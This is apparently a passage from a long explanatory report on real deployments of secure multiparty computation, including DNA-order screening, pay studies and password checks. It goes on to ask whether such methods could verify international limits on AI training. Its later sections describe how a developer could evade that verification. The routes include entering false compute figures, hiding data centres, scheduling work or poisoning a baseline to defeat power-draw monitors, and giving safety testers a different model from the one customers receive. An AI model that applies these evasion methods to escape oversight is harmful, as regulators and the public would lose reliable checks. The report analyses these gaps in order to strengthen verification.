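As in the password example, a window's hash is 7, the company blinds it with the power 3, and everyone keeps only remainders after dividing by 47. The company sends the blinded hash, 14, to both servers. Server 1 raises it to the power 18, which is 2 × 9, and returns 16. Server 2 raises it to the power −13 and returns 9. The company multiplies the two answers to get 144, which leaves a remainder of 3. Multiplying the answers adds their powers, and 18 − 13 = 5, so 3 is the fifth power of 14. The company then removes its own blinding and gets 28, the fifth power of 7.

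It then sends 28 to the database, which holds the same kind of number for every window on the list. The database accepts the order, accepts it with an alert, or denies it. A company may override this result, but a benchtop machine must follow it.

Baum and colleagues illustrated the design with five keyservers, any three of which are enough. The table shows what each party learns.

| Party | Learns | Does not learn |
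|---|---|---|
| Company | Whether the order matches, and which public hazards it matches | The rest of the list |
| Keyserver | How many windows the company sent | The windows, the list or the result |
| Database | The order's length, any matches, and possibly whether two orders share a window | The parts of the order that match nothing |

A dishonest user could try to discover the list by submitting guesses. The keyservers limit this by capping how many windows they process in a given time.

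### When a keyserver fails or cheats

If one keyserver is offline, the company sends its windows to another set of three. An intruder who breaks into two keyservers learns nothing about the key. The keyservers also regularly replace their pieces of the key with new ones that can't be combined with the old, so an intruder has to steal three pieces between replacements. Someone who did that could work out the list and customers' orders from their hashed versions.

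In the prototype that Baum and colleagues tested, SecureDNA ran all the keyservers on Amazon's cloud. Splitting the key guarded against a hacker or a single dishonest employee, but customers still had to trust SecureDNA itself.

The 2024 design assumed that the keyservers would follow the protocol. One wrong answer from a keyserver would make the hash wrong, and the company would not notice. Baum, Berlips and colleagues added a check against this in *Efficient Maliciously Secure Oblivious Exponentiations*, and SecureDNA has deployed it.

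The check uses one extra query. Suppose the servers should square every number, and the company wants the squares of 3 and 5. The company can work out one correct answer from published information, for example that 30 squared is 900. It adds 2 to its queries, because 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The correct answers, 4, 9 and 25, multiply to 900, while a wrong answer would almost certainly give a different product. The company blinds each query differently, so a dishonest server can't tell which one is the check or make its errors cancel out.

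If the product is wrong, the company can find out which server cheated, provided that most of the servers are honest. In every test, the check added less than 5% to the computation, which is among the lowest overheads for malicious security in any of these deployments. The overhead is this low partly because the check assumes that the company is honest. The check also covers only the keyservers, so Baum and colleagues suggested guarding against a dishonest database by keeping three copies of it and accepting the majority answer.

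### Speed and false alarms

The prototype cost about $8,000 a year to run and could screen ten billion letters of DNA in that time. Baum and colleagues estimated that $50,000 of hardware could screen the world's orders for five years. A typical check took less time than most web pages take to load.

The developers also screened over 150,000 real orders, totaling 67 million DNA letters, from companies in the United States, Europe and China. The system denied 0.41% of the sequences and allowed another 0.91% with an alert. The developers investigated each match with a hazard and found none that had arisen by chance. They estimated that fewer than 100 orders a day worldwide would receive an initial denial.

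The claim of no false alarms depends on what counts as a false alarm. Nearly two in five of the denied sequences came from unlisted viruses related to a listed one. Almost all of these viruses cause disease in people or animals, so a denial may be sensible, but a laboratory with permission to study one would consider the denial a false alarm.

Conventional software can also be fast. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security lists a commercial tool, FAST-NA Scanner, whose maker advertises a speed of more than 10,000 letters a second and a false-positive rate below 2%. SecureDNA's keyservers processed 4,400 letters a second on small machines. Its developers compared it with older methods, which search for similar sequences and leave experts to review many of the results. MPC is therefore fast enough for this task, but it isn't the reason screening is fast.

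A useful screening system must catch hazards as well as avoid false alarms. Since August 2025, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run monthly tests, which SecureDNA and two other organisations distribute. DNA companies label 1,000 sequences, and NIST grades 400 of them. By July 2026 the median company had caught about 97% of the hazardous sequences, according to NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences*. The results are anonymous and cover companies that use different screening tools, so they don't show how well SecureDNA performs.

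It is also unclear how widely companies use the system. Baum and colleagues reported that it was in operation but did not give the number of participating companies in either paper. Donors paid for its development and the service is free, so even wide use would not show that companies would pay for the privacy.

### Had secrecy kept companies from screening?

Companies were screening DNA orders long before SecureDNA existed. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, trace voluntary screening software to the mid-2000s. According to EBRC's *Strengthening a Safe and Secure Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening Ecosystem* (2025), an industry group called the International Gene Synthesis Consortium introduced screening measures in 2009, and the US health department recommended screening in 2010. Baum and colleagues cited an estimate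 that the consortium's members handle 80% of the world's DNA synthesis.

Some companies screen orders on their own computers, so they don't have to show them to anyone else. Others hire a contractor. *Competitive Compliance* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, describes contractors that take over the whole job, including checks on customers. It reports that the tools are generally fairly cheap and that the skilled staff who review flagged orders are the greater burden.

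Companies that don't screen seem to have had commercial reasons. Severance and Jordan of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, wrote in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* that suppliers with only private customers have little reason to pay for screening. Responsible companies then compete with those that skip the checks. *Compounding Asymmetries in Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026) also cites technical, economic and governance gaps. None of this suggests that many companies refused to screen because they would have had to reveal their orders.

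SecureDNA could still persuade more of them, because it is free and needs less expert review. But it is free because of donations, and it needs less review because harmless windows were carefully removed. Neither requires MPC. MPC lets SecureDNA keep a central list that it can update daily without reading orders or giving out copies of the list. That would be a real advantage if the list contained unpublished threats. With only public hazards on the list, a company could get much of the same benefit from ordinary software with regular updates.

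The case for secrecy is stronger for benchtop machines. Some customers buy them to keep their designs private, which they couldn't do if an outside service read every job. *Securing benchtop DNA synthesizers*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), another US think tank, concludes that cryptography can make central screening possible even for machines with no network connection.

### What the law required in 2026

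On 5 November 2026 the White House issued a national screening policy that applies to anyone who spends federal life sciences funding on synthetic DNA. Once it takes full effect in October 2027, these buyers may use only approved suppliers, which must screen every order of 50 letters or more. The policy replaces a 2024 framework under which suppliers mostly vouched for themselves. NIST will test the screening services, and the health department will publish a list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. A buyer who breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

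The policy limits how private screening can be. Screening services must report flagged orders to federal authorities such as the FBI, and suppliers must keep records for at least eight years. SecureDNA's approach could fit these rules, since it hides orders that match nothing and the supplier has the original of any order that matches. A service that returned only an anonymous yes or no would not meet the reporting requirement.

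The policy doesn't cover private laboratories and individuals who don't receive federal money. Bills in both houses of Congress would go further. One, from Senators Cotton and Klobuchar, would cover every company that sells to US customers (AEI, *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*). GEN's *Open Letter* (2026) reports that scientists, security experts and former White House officials called in June for mandatory screening, but Congress had not passed a bill by mid-November. The UK, the EU and New Zealand have their own initiatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that US rules could spread screening abroad, because foreign companies would have to comply to sell to American customers.

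Screening protects only against orders placed with companies that take part. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* estimates that about 80% of commercial providers must screen to reduce the risk meaningfully. *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets a 2030 target of more than 80% of companies checking both orders and customers. The consortium's 80% figure is its share of the DNA produced, most of which can come from a few large companies, so it does not show that 80% of companies screen.

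How well screening works also depends on the list of hazards, no matter how many companies take part. Baum and colleagues expected advances in protein design to gradually make any such list less effective.

### Why an order is harder to falsify than a survey answer

A customer can't get hazardous DNA by submitting a harmless sequence for screening, because the submitted sequence is also the instruction for making the product. The Danish auction had a similar safeguard, because a bid committed the farmer to trade at the stated price. The Boston study had no such safeguard, so an employer could enter the wrong wage bill and still receive the same report as everyone else.

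This holds only if the company makes exactly what it screened. SecureDNA can't ensure that, and Baum and colleagues explicitly assume that the manufacturer wants to avoid making hazards. The database gives the company a signed receipt with the date, the number of windows and the list version. The receipt could help the company defend itself after an accident, but it doesn't prove that the windows came from the DNA in the parcel.

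An inspector can test the link from outside by placing orders. NIST sent orders containing fragments of viral DNA to several companies, and three of the twelve orders went through without follow-up. The companies that filled them may not have screened the orders, may have judged the fragments safe, or may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer. Under the new policy, NIST will run such tests on suppliers as well as screening services.

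The policy requires benchtop machines themselves to refuse any job that an approved screening service hasn't authorised. This is harder to guarantee than a company's internal procedure, because the customer owns the machine. The Institute for Progress recommends security certification for these machines.

The link also covers only the sequence. A customer can still lie about who they are or why they want the DNA, which matters because some laboratories have good reasons to order hazardous sequences. SecureDNA handles this with a signed exemption, in which a biosafety officer approves the organisms their laboratory may work with. The database then ignores matches to those organisms when a member of the laboratory orders with a personal security key. The officer's signature serves the same purpose as the payroll office's signature in Lindell's proposal for checking salaries.

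## What the working deployments have in common

The deployments handle data on sugar beet, wages, passwords and DNA, and their protocols have little in common. The table compares the main cases. It also includes FinTracer, which AUSTRAC has only tested, and two Estonian projects, the industry benchmark, which no longer uses MPC, and the VAT fraud detector, which the tax board turned down.

| Case | What blocked cooperation | Function | Who computes | Security model | Gain from lying | Check on inputs | Realistic alternative | Did use last? |
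|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Danish beet auction | Bids would help Danisco; no agreed auctioneer | Clearing price | Danisco, growers' association, research project | Semi-honest | Small | Binding bids, contract register | Consultancy | Until 2015, according to Partisia |
| Boston pay study | Liability for storing pay data | Sums | University, Women's Workforce Council | Semi-honest | Small | Warnings in the browser | Compulsory reporting | Since 2015 |
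| Estonian student study | Tax secrecy | Linked statistics | Two state bodies, Cybernetica | Semi-honest | None apparent | Official records | Anonymised data or a secure room | One study, then a second |
| Estonian industry benchmark | Rivals on the association's board | Sorted columns | Three servers, one administrator | Semi-honest | Small | None reported | Data without names | Two rounds |
| Google password check | Users would not send passwords | List lookup | User's device, Google | Server could lie | Thieves can test guesses | Slow hash only | Prefix lookup | Yes, in Chrome |
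| Google advertising sales | Businesses would not show customer lists | Count and sum of matches | The two businesses | Semi-honest | Large for the website | Contracts | Trusted third party | Yes, daily runs |
| JPMorgan share matching | Clients hid their orders | Smaller of two quantities | Bank and two clients | Malicious clients, semi-honest bank | Small | Orders can become trades | Bank's own partial list | Since 2021 |
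| Firefox statistics | Mozilla's privacy rules | Sums and histograms | Mozilla, ISRG | Malicious browsers; servers could falsify totals | Small | Proof of permitted range | Volunteers or Oblivious HTTP | Since 2023 |
| SecureDNA | Little; many firms already screened | List lookup | Keyservers and a database | Malicious keyservers | Large for an attacker | The order is what the firm makes | Software on the firm's own computers | Running; extent unknown |
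| FinTracer | Bank secrecy and tipping-off laws | Accounts reached by suspect money | AUSTRAC, four banks | Relies on AUSTRAC's honesty | Possible for a bank | AUSTRAC investigates matches | A law allowing readable exchange | Tests only |
| Estonian VAT detector | Fear of a state database of trade secrets | Mismatched invoices | Tax board, traders' association, registry centre (planned) | Semi-honest | Large for fraudsters | The trading partner's report | Ordinary database | Never used |

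The most useful cases for testing whether a condition is necessary are those that lack it, because any that work show it isn't. But a system can work in one sense and not another, since it can keep every input secret and still give a wrong answer, or a right answer that nobody will pay for.

### Keeping the inputs secret

MPC protects inputs only while the computing parties don't pool their pieces, so planners look for operators with separate interests. Danisco and the growers' association are the best example. Other systems have run without such a pair. One administrator set up all three servers for the Estonian benchmark, SecureDNA ran every keyserver in its prototype, and Mozilla chose a friendly non-profit as its partner. Pooling the pieces would not have changed the answers, so a project can be adopted without separate interests and run for years before the weaker secrecy harms anyone.

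Suitable operators are hard to find. UaESMC's *Requirements specification based on the interviews* (2012), from an EU-funded project on making MPC usable, reports 24 interviews in six countries, 15 of them in Estonia, with security specialists and possible users in banking, farming and health care. A biomedical researcher doubted that Estonia had three organisations that could run the servers and would be sure not to collude. The student study found three within three years, though two belonged to the state. In 2026 Jones and Geoghegan still considered finding a second operator the hardest barrier.

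Data owners can avoid the search by running the computation themselves, as in the password check and the advertising system. They can then also refuse any computation by not taking part, as the Ministry of Finance's IT centre could in the Estonian student study. In the summer of 2025, 28 researchers and practitioners met at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to discuss how to get privacy-preserving technology into use. According to Blanton and Kamm's *Building Privacy-Preserving Technologies of Societal Impact*, one group thought MPC would still be useful if secure enclaves were perfectly safe and homomorphic encryption were fast, partly because data owners who run a server can refuse a computation.

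Participants still have to trust the software, even when MPC removes the need to trust one another. *It is not (only) about privacy* (Agahari, Ofe and de Reuver, 2022) drew this conclusion from 23 interviews about a hypothetical marketplace for car data. It also found that MPC changed firms' views of control, trust and risk only if the firms saw a benefit in sharing, were well prepared, and did not regard the data as sensitive. The last condition is awkward because MPC is meant to protect sensitive data. Trust in the software may also be premature, since the security of actual MPC programs is understudied according to MPC in the Wild, a research project that held a workshop at Aarhus University in 2026.

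The published result has to be acceptable as well. In *Secure Multiparty Computation: A Case Study*, which records the lessons of a US federal pilot, the contractor Stealth Software Technologies expected that credit bureaus and financial firms unwilling to share data without MPC would also refuse to release unaltered results. Most of the systems in regular use limit what the result reveals. Boston sets a minimum number of employers, Firefox's servers add noise, and JPMorgan reveals only trades that both clients want. The advertising system is the exception, because its totals are safe to release only if neither business has planted entries to single somebody out.

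### Getting a true answer

In most working deployments, participants have little reason to lie. An MPC specialist told the UaESMC interviewers that the technology assumes people gain more from the computation than from manipulating it.

In two working systems, participants may have reason to lie about their inputs. A customer who wants dangerous DNA has reason to deceive SecureDNA, but the company making the DNA produces only the sequences it screened. The advertising system has no safeguard as strong against a website that pads its list. Its daily use shows that businesses accept the totals but doesn't establish that the totals are correct.

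Participants don't need to share an interest in a correct result either. Firefox users have no stake in Mozilla's statistics, but each browser can change a count by only one, so a few false reports do little harm. Participants with no motive to lie can still make mistakes, as the Boston study showed.

More accurately, participants either have little to gain from false data or face something outside the protocol that exposes or penalizes it. A binding bid does this, and so can a second record of the same event. The Estonian VAT prototype compared what buyers and sellers reported. The *Repository of Use Cases* from the UK government's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI) describes a United Nations pilot that compared one country's recorded exports with its partner's recorded imports. Such comparisons catch one party lying, but not two parties who agree on the same false figure.

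A Dutch proposal for checking batteries shows what happens without either safeguard. EU rules set minimum shares of recycled material, including 16% for cobalt and 6% for nickel. *Multi-Party Computation as a Data Sharing Solution for Compliance Monitoring* (Agahari, Rukanova and colleagues, 2024) imagines a manufacturer whose batteries contain 10% recycled cobalt and 3% recycled nickel. The regulator would learn that both fall short, but not the percentages or the recipe. However, the manufacturer prepares the figures itself, so if it entered 16% and 6%, the regulator would see two passes. The researchers had also considered using MPC to cross-check invoices, which would be harder to fake if the supplier's records had to match.

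Secrecy can make this problem worse, because nobody can look through the data for implausible entries. The Dagstuhl participants agreed that MPC does not help authenticate inputs and may hinder checks on them unless designers take special measures.

Malicious security can't ensure that inputs are true, and many deployments don't use it. *CryptDough* (2026), which describes an MPC analytics system, notes that security requirements vary widely between uses. Vaca Humanes, González Seco and colleagues (2025) added a semi-honest option to a platform they demonstrated for advertising, because it used fewer resources and was more practical in some settings. This is reasonable where the operators have nothing to gain from a false result. Semi-honest security doesn't protect the result from operators who would gain by falsifying it, even if every input is true.

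### Who adopts MPC and keeps using it

Every system covered here that is in regular use computes something simple, such as a sum, a comparison or a lookup. The Estonian student study is the main example of a more complicated computation, and its data took 16 days to prepare. Complicated functions are therefore possible for a single study whose users can wait.

Fixing the function in advance causes difficulties. The Estonian tax board did not want to show the other operators how it chose suspects. Researchers often don't know what to ask until they have seen the data, and a representative of Estonia's statistics office told the UaESMC interviewers that the office needed a full overview to guarantee quality. The US pilot had the same problem when the team found that its first financial dataset lacked variables the study needed. The team also had to write special code for linear regression,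 a standard statistical method, because its database software could not handle it.

Every case had a sponsor who organised the work and paid for it, so the table can't show what happens without one. Some evidence comes from the Dagstuhl participants, who spoke of a "PET graveyard" (PETs are privacy-enhancing technologies) of pilots that never reached the market, and said that projects typically end up there when research funding stops. Dan Bogdanov of Cybernetica told them that money for pilots was fairly easy to find, but the money and skills to keep a system running were not.

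It seems to matter whether the sponsor wants the answer. Google, JPMorgan and Mozilla pay for systems that serve their own businesses. But in the US pilot, JPMorgan was asked for data for somebody else's study. The data was artificial and publicly listed, yet approval was still pending after about three months. The team concluded that a private partner needs a business reason before it will involve its lawyers. The Department of Veterans Affairs saw a benefit for veterans and was easier to work with, though an internal reorganisation delayed its data too.

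A sponsor also has to satisfy people with different worries. Qin, Lapets and colleagues report in *Deploying MPC for Social Good* that in Boston, lawyers cared about liability, IT staff about auditing, personnel staff about ease of use, and the Council about participation. *Exploring Design and Governance Challenges in the Development of Privacy-Preserving Computation* (Agrawal, Binns and colleagues, 2021) draws on 2020 interviews with nine specialists: three cryptography researchers, three people from industry, two policy experts and a designer. One researcher said it was very hard to get the right people, with the right incentives, into the same room. Google and JPMorgan had fewer people to bring together because they had no outside operator to recruit.

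Fear of liability helped in Boston and Denmark, where organisations preferred not to hold the data. It can't be a general requirement, since the Estonian agencies already held their records and would keep them. This fear may also lead organisations to choose something simpler. *Secure and Trustworthy Computing 2.0 Vision Statement* (2023) warns that they may prefer a good-enough solution that complies with privacy rules. One hospital told the US team that it preferred matching records by secure hashing, because it had seen that method in an earlier city-wide study.

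Approval from a regulator or data owner is essential only where a rule blocks the cooperation. Nobody needed a regulator's permission to match shoe buyers with website visitors. But in German towns, Ágnes Kiss of the SINE Foundation found that data protection was a crucial concern and that trust between the parties was not the main barrier. A Swedish official told the UaESMC interviewers that the tax office could release data or withhold it, but had no legal way to reveal only that an income exceeded some amount. Such obstacles can change. An Estonian security official said in the same interviews that the country's law had no adequate concept for MPC, and less than two years later the Data Protection Inspectorate cleared the student study.

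Even then, the law may give organisations no reason to choose MPC. Meiko Jensen, a privacy researcher at Karlstad University, told the Dagstuhl seminar that weaker technologies may satisfy the GDPR, and that MPC adds administrative and legal complications. Several UaESMC interviewees were content with their existing arrangements. The Nord Pool electricity exchange, for instance, acted as a neutral third party, and its representative said that clients trusted it.

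### The missing failures

Most of what is known about these systems comes from the people who built them, who have much more reason to publish successes than failures. Cybernetica's researchers deserve credit for describing both the benchmark that stopped using their software and the tax board that turned it down.

Public lists do little to correct this. CDEI's repository has 46 entries, 15 of them labelled MPC. Ten of these are listed as "products", two as pilots, two as proofs of concept and one as in development, and there is no label for projects that have ended. The ten products include the Danish auction and the Estonian benchmark, which had both stopped using MPC years before CDEI added them in 2021. Another entry credits MPC with raising the number of Boston employers in a study from 69 to 123, although the study used MPC in both years and the number later fell to 101.

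The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which now publishes the *Repository of Privacy Enhancing Technologies (PETs) Use Cases*, states that it relies on public or supplied information and has not accessed the systems. The repository's *Finance and Insurance* page still describes AUSTRAC's platform as in development, in an entry dated July 2021. Specialists can also lose track of a project's status. The Dagstuhl participants named TMNL, the Dutch banks' joint venture, as a model for funding such work a year after the banks had decided to close it.

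Problems that people solved without MPC are even less likely to appear. Singapore's COSMIC and Britain's compulsory pay reporting dealt with problems much like those in the table, but someone looking for MPC deployments would not find either. The interview studies have a similar gap, because Agrawal and colleagues and the Dagstuhl organisers mostly heard from people who work on the technology. The UaESMC interviews are valuable because they included people who saw no need for it.

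This bias can make an irrelevant feature look like a condition for success. Suppose 100 projects try MPC, 90 have a sponsor, and one in ten succeeds with or without one. If only the successful teams publish, readers will find ten projects, nine with sponsors, and may conclude that sponsorship helped them succeed. The bias can also hide real obstacles. De Viti and colleagues blamed high costs for limiting adoption, but cost decided few of the cases in the table, perhaps because projects that were too slow never got far enough to be included.

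The conditions for adoption are therefore plausible guesses. With so few recorded failures, nobody can say how much a paying sponsor or a simple function improves a project's chances. The conditions for secrecy and truth are much firmer because they follow from how the protocols work, not from which cases were published. A counterexample can also rule out a supposed condition, even if many failures went unrecorded. Firefox's statistics, for example, show that participants need not care about the result.

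## Whether the conditions hold when an AI developer may want to deceive

AI verification makes it harder to get true inputs and to find computing parties that won't collude. A developer that has broken a rule has a strong reason to enter a false figure, and the organisations available to run the servers may be rivals.

### What a verifier has to establish

Suppose an agreement limits how much computing a developer may use to train a model, bans some kinds of training data and requires safety tests before release. The verifier needs to know how much computing the developer used in total, whether it trained any undeclared models, and what data it used. The verifier also has to check that customers get the same model that passed the tests.

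Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, broke this task into four questions:

- Are the developer's declarations accurate?
- Does the declared work follow the rules?
- Did known data centres do anything undeclared?
- Are there data centres that nobody has declared?

MPC can help answer the question about rules because it can test hidden data against them. The other three questions are about whether the data matches reality, which an MPC protocol can't check.

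Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU's AI Act and a US executive order, since revoked, both relied on computing figures that developers reported themselves. The EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical way to check these figures.

### Five developers and one false figure

Suppose five developers each agree to use no more than 100 units of computing to train a model, where a unit is 10²⁴ operations. Rivals would learn about their plans from the exact figures, so the developers use MPC to compare each hidden figure with the limit. Four are within the limit. The fifth, Elm, has used 180 units but enters 90.

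| Developer | Alder | Beech | Cedar | Damson | Elm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Units used | 60 | 85 | 40 | 95 | 180 |
| Units entered | 60 | 85 | 40 | 95 | 90 |
| Published result | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit | Within limit |

The protocol runs correctly, but the result is false, and the other four can't tell because nobody else sees Elm's figure of 90. Malicious security would catch a server altering that figure, and a zero-knowledge proof could confirm that it lies in the permitted range, but neither would reveal that it is false. A trusted accountant who worked only from the submitted figures would make the same mistake, though a human accountant might ask for the electricity bill to check them.

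*Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020) treats keeping an input private and verifying it as separate problems, and notes that privacy is in tension with verification. It compares privacy to a letter's envelope and verification to its signature. But a signature only shows who wrote the letter, so Elm could sign its 90 even if the figure were false.

An employer in the Boston study had little to gain from reporting a false wage bill. But Elm gets to keep a model that it should not have trained if it lies, so the developers with the most to hide have the strongest reason to lie.

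Publishing the total as well would help a little. The declared total is 370 units and the true one is 460. If chip sales and electricity use suggested that the five had used well over 400 units, the others would know that somebody had lied, but not who.

### The data centre that never takes part

Elm could have done all 180 units of work in a known data centre and reported half the figure. Or it could have used 90 units there and another 90 in a data centre that nobody else knows about. In the second case, 90 is the correct total for the machines the verifier can inspect, so better meters on those machines would not reveal the other 90.

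Hiding a data centre of this size may be possible. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that satellites reliably detect data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, but might miss smaller ones. If each chip managed 400 trillion operations a second, that many chips could do Elm's hidden 90 units in less than nine months.

Those chips would be about 0.05% of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them and attributed another 1.1 million to China without naming the owners. Koopmanschap and Barten concluded that hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner. Knowing who owns a chip doesn't always reveal where it is.

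They divided enforcement into controlling known chips, tracking new ones and finding hidden ones. They argued that as dangerous models need less computing, finding hidden chips will become impossible before the other two tasks do. New chips are easier to track because few companies can make them. TSMC produces nearly all the advanced processors, and three firms make the high-speed memory they need. If tracking worked, inspectors would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began.

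States might also hide data centres in unusual places. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers the seabed, though it is unclear whether anyone could build a data centre there that is large enough to train a leading model. Baker and colleagues pointed out that a state might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of building underwater, so more people would be able to reveal the secret.

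MPC could make some of this search easier. A chip maker could enter its sales to Elm, and Elm could enter the number of chips in its declared data centres. The servers would reveal only whether the numbers matched. This is the same kind of check as Estonia's comparison of buyers' and sellers' invoices, and it has the same weakness. Elm could pass the check by buying its extra chips through a company that nobody connects with it.

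### Fixing the record in advance

One way to restrict lying is to make developers commit to their records before they know what the verifier will ask. Each week, Elm could append a random number to its computing log and publish a hash of the two. The hash reveals nothing about the log, but Elm can't later produce a different log that matches it.

MPC can use such commitments. *SecDVA* (2026), a system for judging the value of a dataset before a sale, requires the seller to prove that the data it splits among the servers matches an earlier public commitment. The seller therefore can't offer good data for valuation and then deliver something else. Checking the match by recomputing the commitment within the MPC is slow because standard commitments use operations that are inefficient in MPC.

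A commitment doesn't make the log true, because Elm could write a false log every week from the start. It would have to keep the false log consistent with its electricity bills, staff rotas and saved copies of the model, without knowing which of these the verifier would ask for. That is harder than inventing one number at the end of the year, but a well-organised company could do it, especially if the hidden work took place elsewhere.

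### Readings the developer can't write

The computing figure would be more reliable if it came from a device rather than from Elm's staff. Lindell similarly suggests having the payroll office sign Ben's salary. But Elm is like Ben if he ran the payroll office, because it owns the chips, controls the building and may have months to tamper with the device that signs the figure.

AI chips could record their own work and sign the records. Baker and colleagues thought this could leave the smallest margin of error, but they also described a poor security record, including protected chips that researchers working alone had broken on small budgets. If the hardware had a flaw, owners might have to replace millions of chips. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Ansari cites an estimate that secure counters would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four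 years to spread widely. A state could also add a secret weakness during design or manufacture, which would affect every chip in a production run.

Another approach monitors the cables and leaves the chips unchanged. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes everything entering or leaving a data centre. The operator keeps the original data, and the verifier keeps the hashes and can later demand the data behind any of them. Optical splitters let both sides observe the same light signal, so the operator can confirm that only hashes reach the verifier. Neither side has to trust a processor the other supplied.

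The device is meant to stop Elm from sending the results of secret work out through the cables, not to stop the work itself. It relies on guards or cameras to notice an extra cable or someone carrying out a disk. Cankaya and colleagues left undeclared data centres out of the design.

Power meters don't need access to data, but they put only a loose limit on hidden work. Suppose Elm's declared work could honestly use anywhere from 60 to 100 units of electricity, depending on the number format and how the chips run. Elm does the work for 60 and spends the other 40 on hidden training, so the meter reads 100, which is still within the honest range. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, measured these ranges on Nvidia's A100 chips. In the worst case, a perfect meter could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the chip could do in the declared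 format. The figure can exceed 100% because the hidden work may use a faster format. A schedule they designed to evade the meter could hide at least 41%.

If the verifier could also re-run the declared work under known conditions, the limit fell to 5.9% in the most restricted case, which is still the output of 5,900 chips in a data centre with 100,000.

A verifier can also use a meter to look for the pattern of training instead of adding up energy. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded the current that one chip drew while doing permitted work, then set an alarm to go off when the current looked different. The alarm caught all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, typically within three seconds, and went off once in almost nine hours of permitted work.

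However, the alarm depends on an honest recording of permitted work. Kimpson added 18 five-second samples of training, 90 seconds in all, to the 340 samples that set the alarm's threshold. The alarm then missed every sample of one kind of hidden training, which ran alongside permitted work. It still caught ordinary training, so a routine test would have suggested that it worked. Elm's false figure would affect the MPC in the same way, since both systems correctly process bad data.

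Power meters for a whole building might be cheaper to install. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) looked for the regular rhythm that large training runs create in a building's power use. In simulations, the best disguise hid training from up to 73% of five-minute checks, but checks over a full day caught at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small trials, this disguise increased the computing needed for training by 93% to 267%. That would be a considerable deterrent if it held for large models, but the verifier can't meter a building it doesn't know about.

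### Re-running part of the work

A developer could save copies of its model throughout training and commit to them. The verifier would then pick random stretches of training, repeat the calculation from one copy to the next and check whether the results match. This could also confirm which data the developer used, because different data would produce a different model.

Random checks work well against widespread falsification. If a share *p* of the records is false, *k* checks find at least one with probability

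1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ.

In an example from Cankaya and colleagues, 3,200 checks have a 96% chance of finding a false record if one record in a thousand is false. The number of checks needed doesn't grow with the size of the data centre.

Even two runs of the same calculation can differ slightly, so the verifier has to decide how much difference to allow. The developer might construct records that pass the test without having done the training. Someone also has to provide computers that both sides trust to repeat the calculation. Ansari rated such methods as still needing research.

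Even a perfect method wouldn't expose Elm if its declared training run was real. Every stretch would match, and the other 90 units don't appear in the records. Baker and colleagues therefore paired re-running, which shows that the declared work took place, with power measurement, which shows how much other work could have been done.

Safety tests have a similar gap, because a developer could submit a cautious model for testing and give customers a different one. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot in which outside organisations tested a Google DeepMind model with secret questions inside a secure enclave. Neither side had to show the other its material. An enclave can prove which software ran inside it, but not that customers receive answers from the same model.

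With the traffic hashes, the verifier could pick some answers that customers had received and check that the tested model produces them. This is the closest AI counterpart to a DNA order, where the sequence the company screens is also the one it makes. The check covers only models that the developer offers to customers, so it would miss a model that Elm used internally.

### People who can look or talk

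Ansari considered six ways to verify claims about AI hardware and rated only physical inspection as ready to use. Inspectors can count chips, check seals and trace cables. But they need permission to enter, have to know which sites to visit, and can't be at every site all the time.

Insiders can reveal activity that no device measured. Baker and colleagues proposed regular private meetings between employees and the verifier, with rewards for reporting violations. They counted 287 named contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4, 529 to Meta's Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, excluding many of the people who built or maintained the data centres. But a secret project could use a much smaller, carefully chosen group, and automation may also reduce the number of people who know what a company is training.

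Baker and colleagues proposed six layers of verification. Three are technical: features built into chips, network monitors and physical sensors. The other three are whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work. They thought that any complete layer could in principle verify an agreement alone, but that a determined state could probably evade the technical layers until researchers had made substantial progress.

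A developer that wants to cheat needs only one weak point in the verification system. Suppose the system has a 95% chance of catching a false figure from a known data centre but only a 20% chance of finding a secret data centre. Elm would build the secret data centre and face a 20% risk of being caught. Improving the cryptography that protects the declared figure would not change that risk.

### Servers run by rivals

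Finding suitable computing parties would be hard even if every input were true. If two rival states each run one server, a protocol that needs an honest majority needs both states to be honest, and it fails as soon as either cheats. Similarly, if five companies ran the computation and three of them had exceeded the limit, those three could pool their pieces, read the other two companies' figures and falsify the result.

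Protocols that tolerate a dishonest majority suit rivals better, because a state's inputs stay secret as long as its own server follows the protocol, whatever the others do. Each state can also write its own software and choose its own hardware, whereas all three laptops in the Danish auction ran code from SIMAP. This is an advantage over a shared chip, because someone may have tampered with the chip's design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite a survey of ways to check for such tampering, which found that none was sufficient alone against a highly capable adversary.

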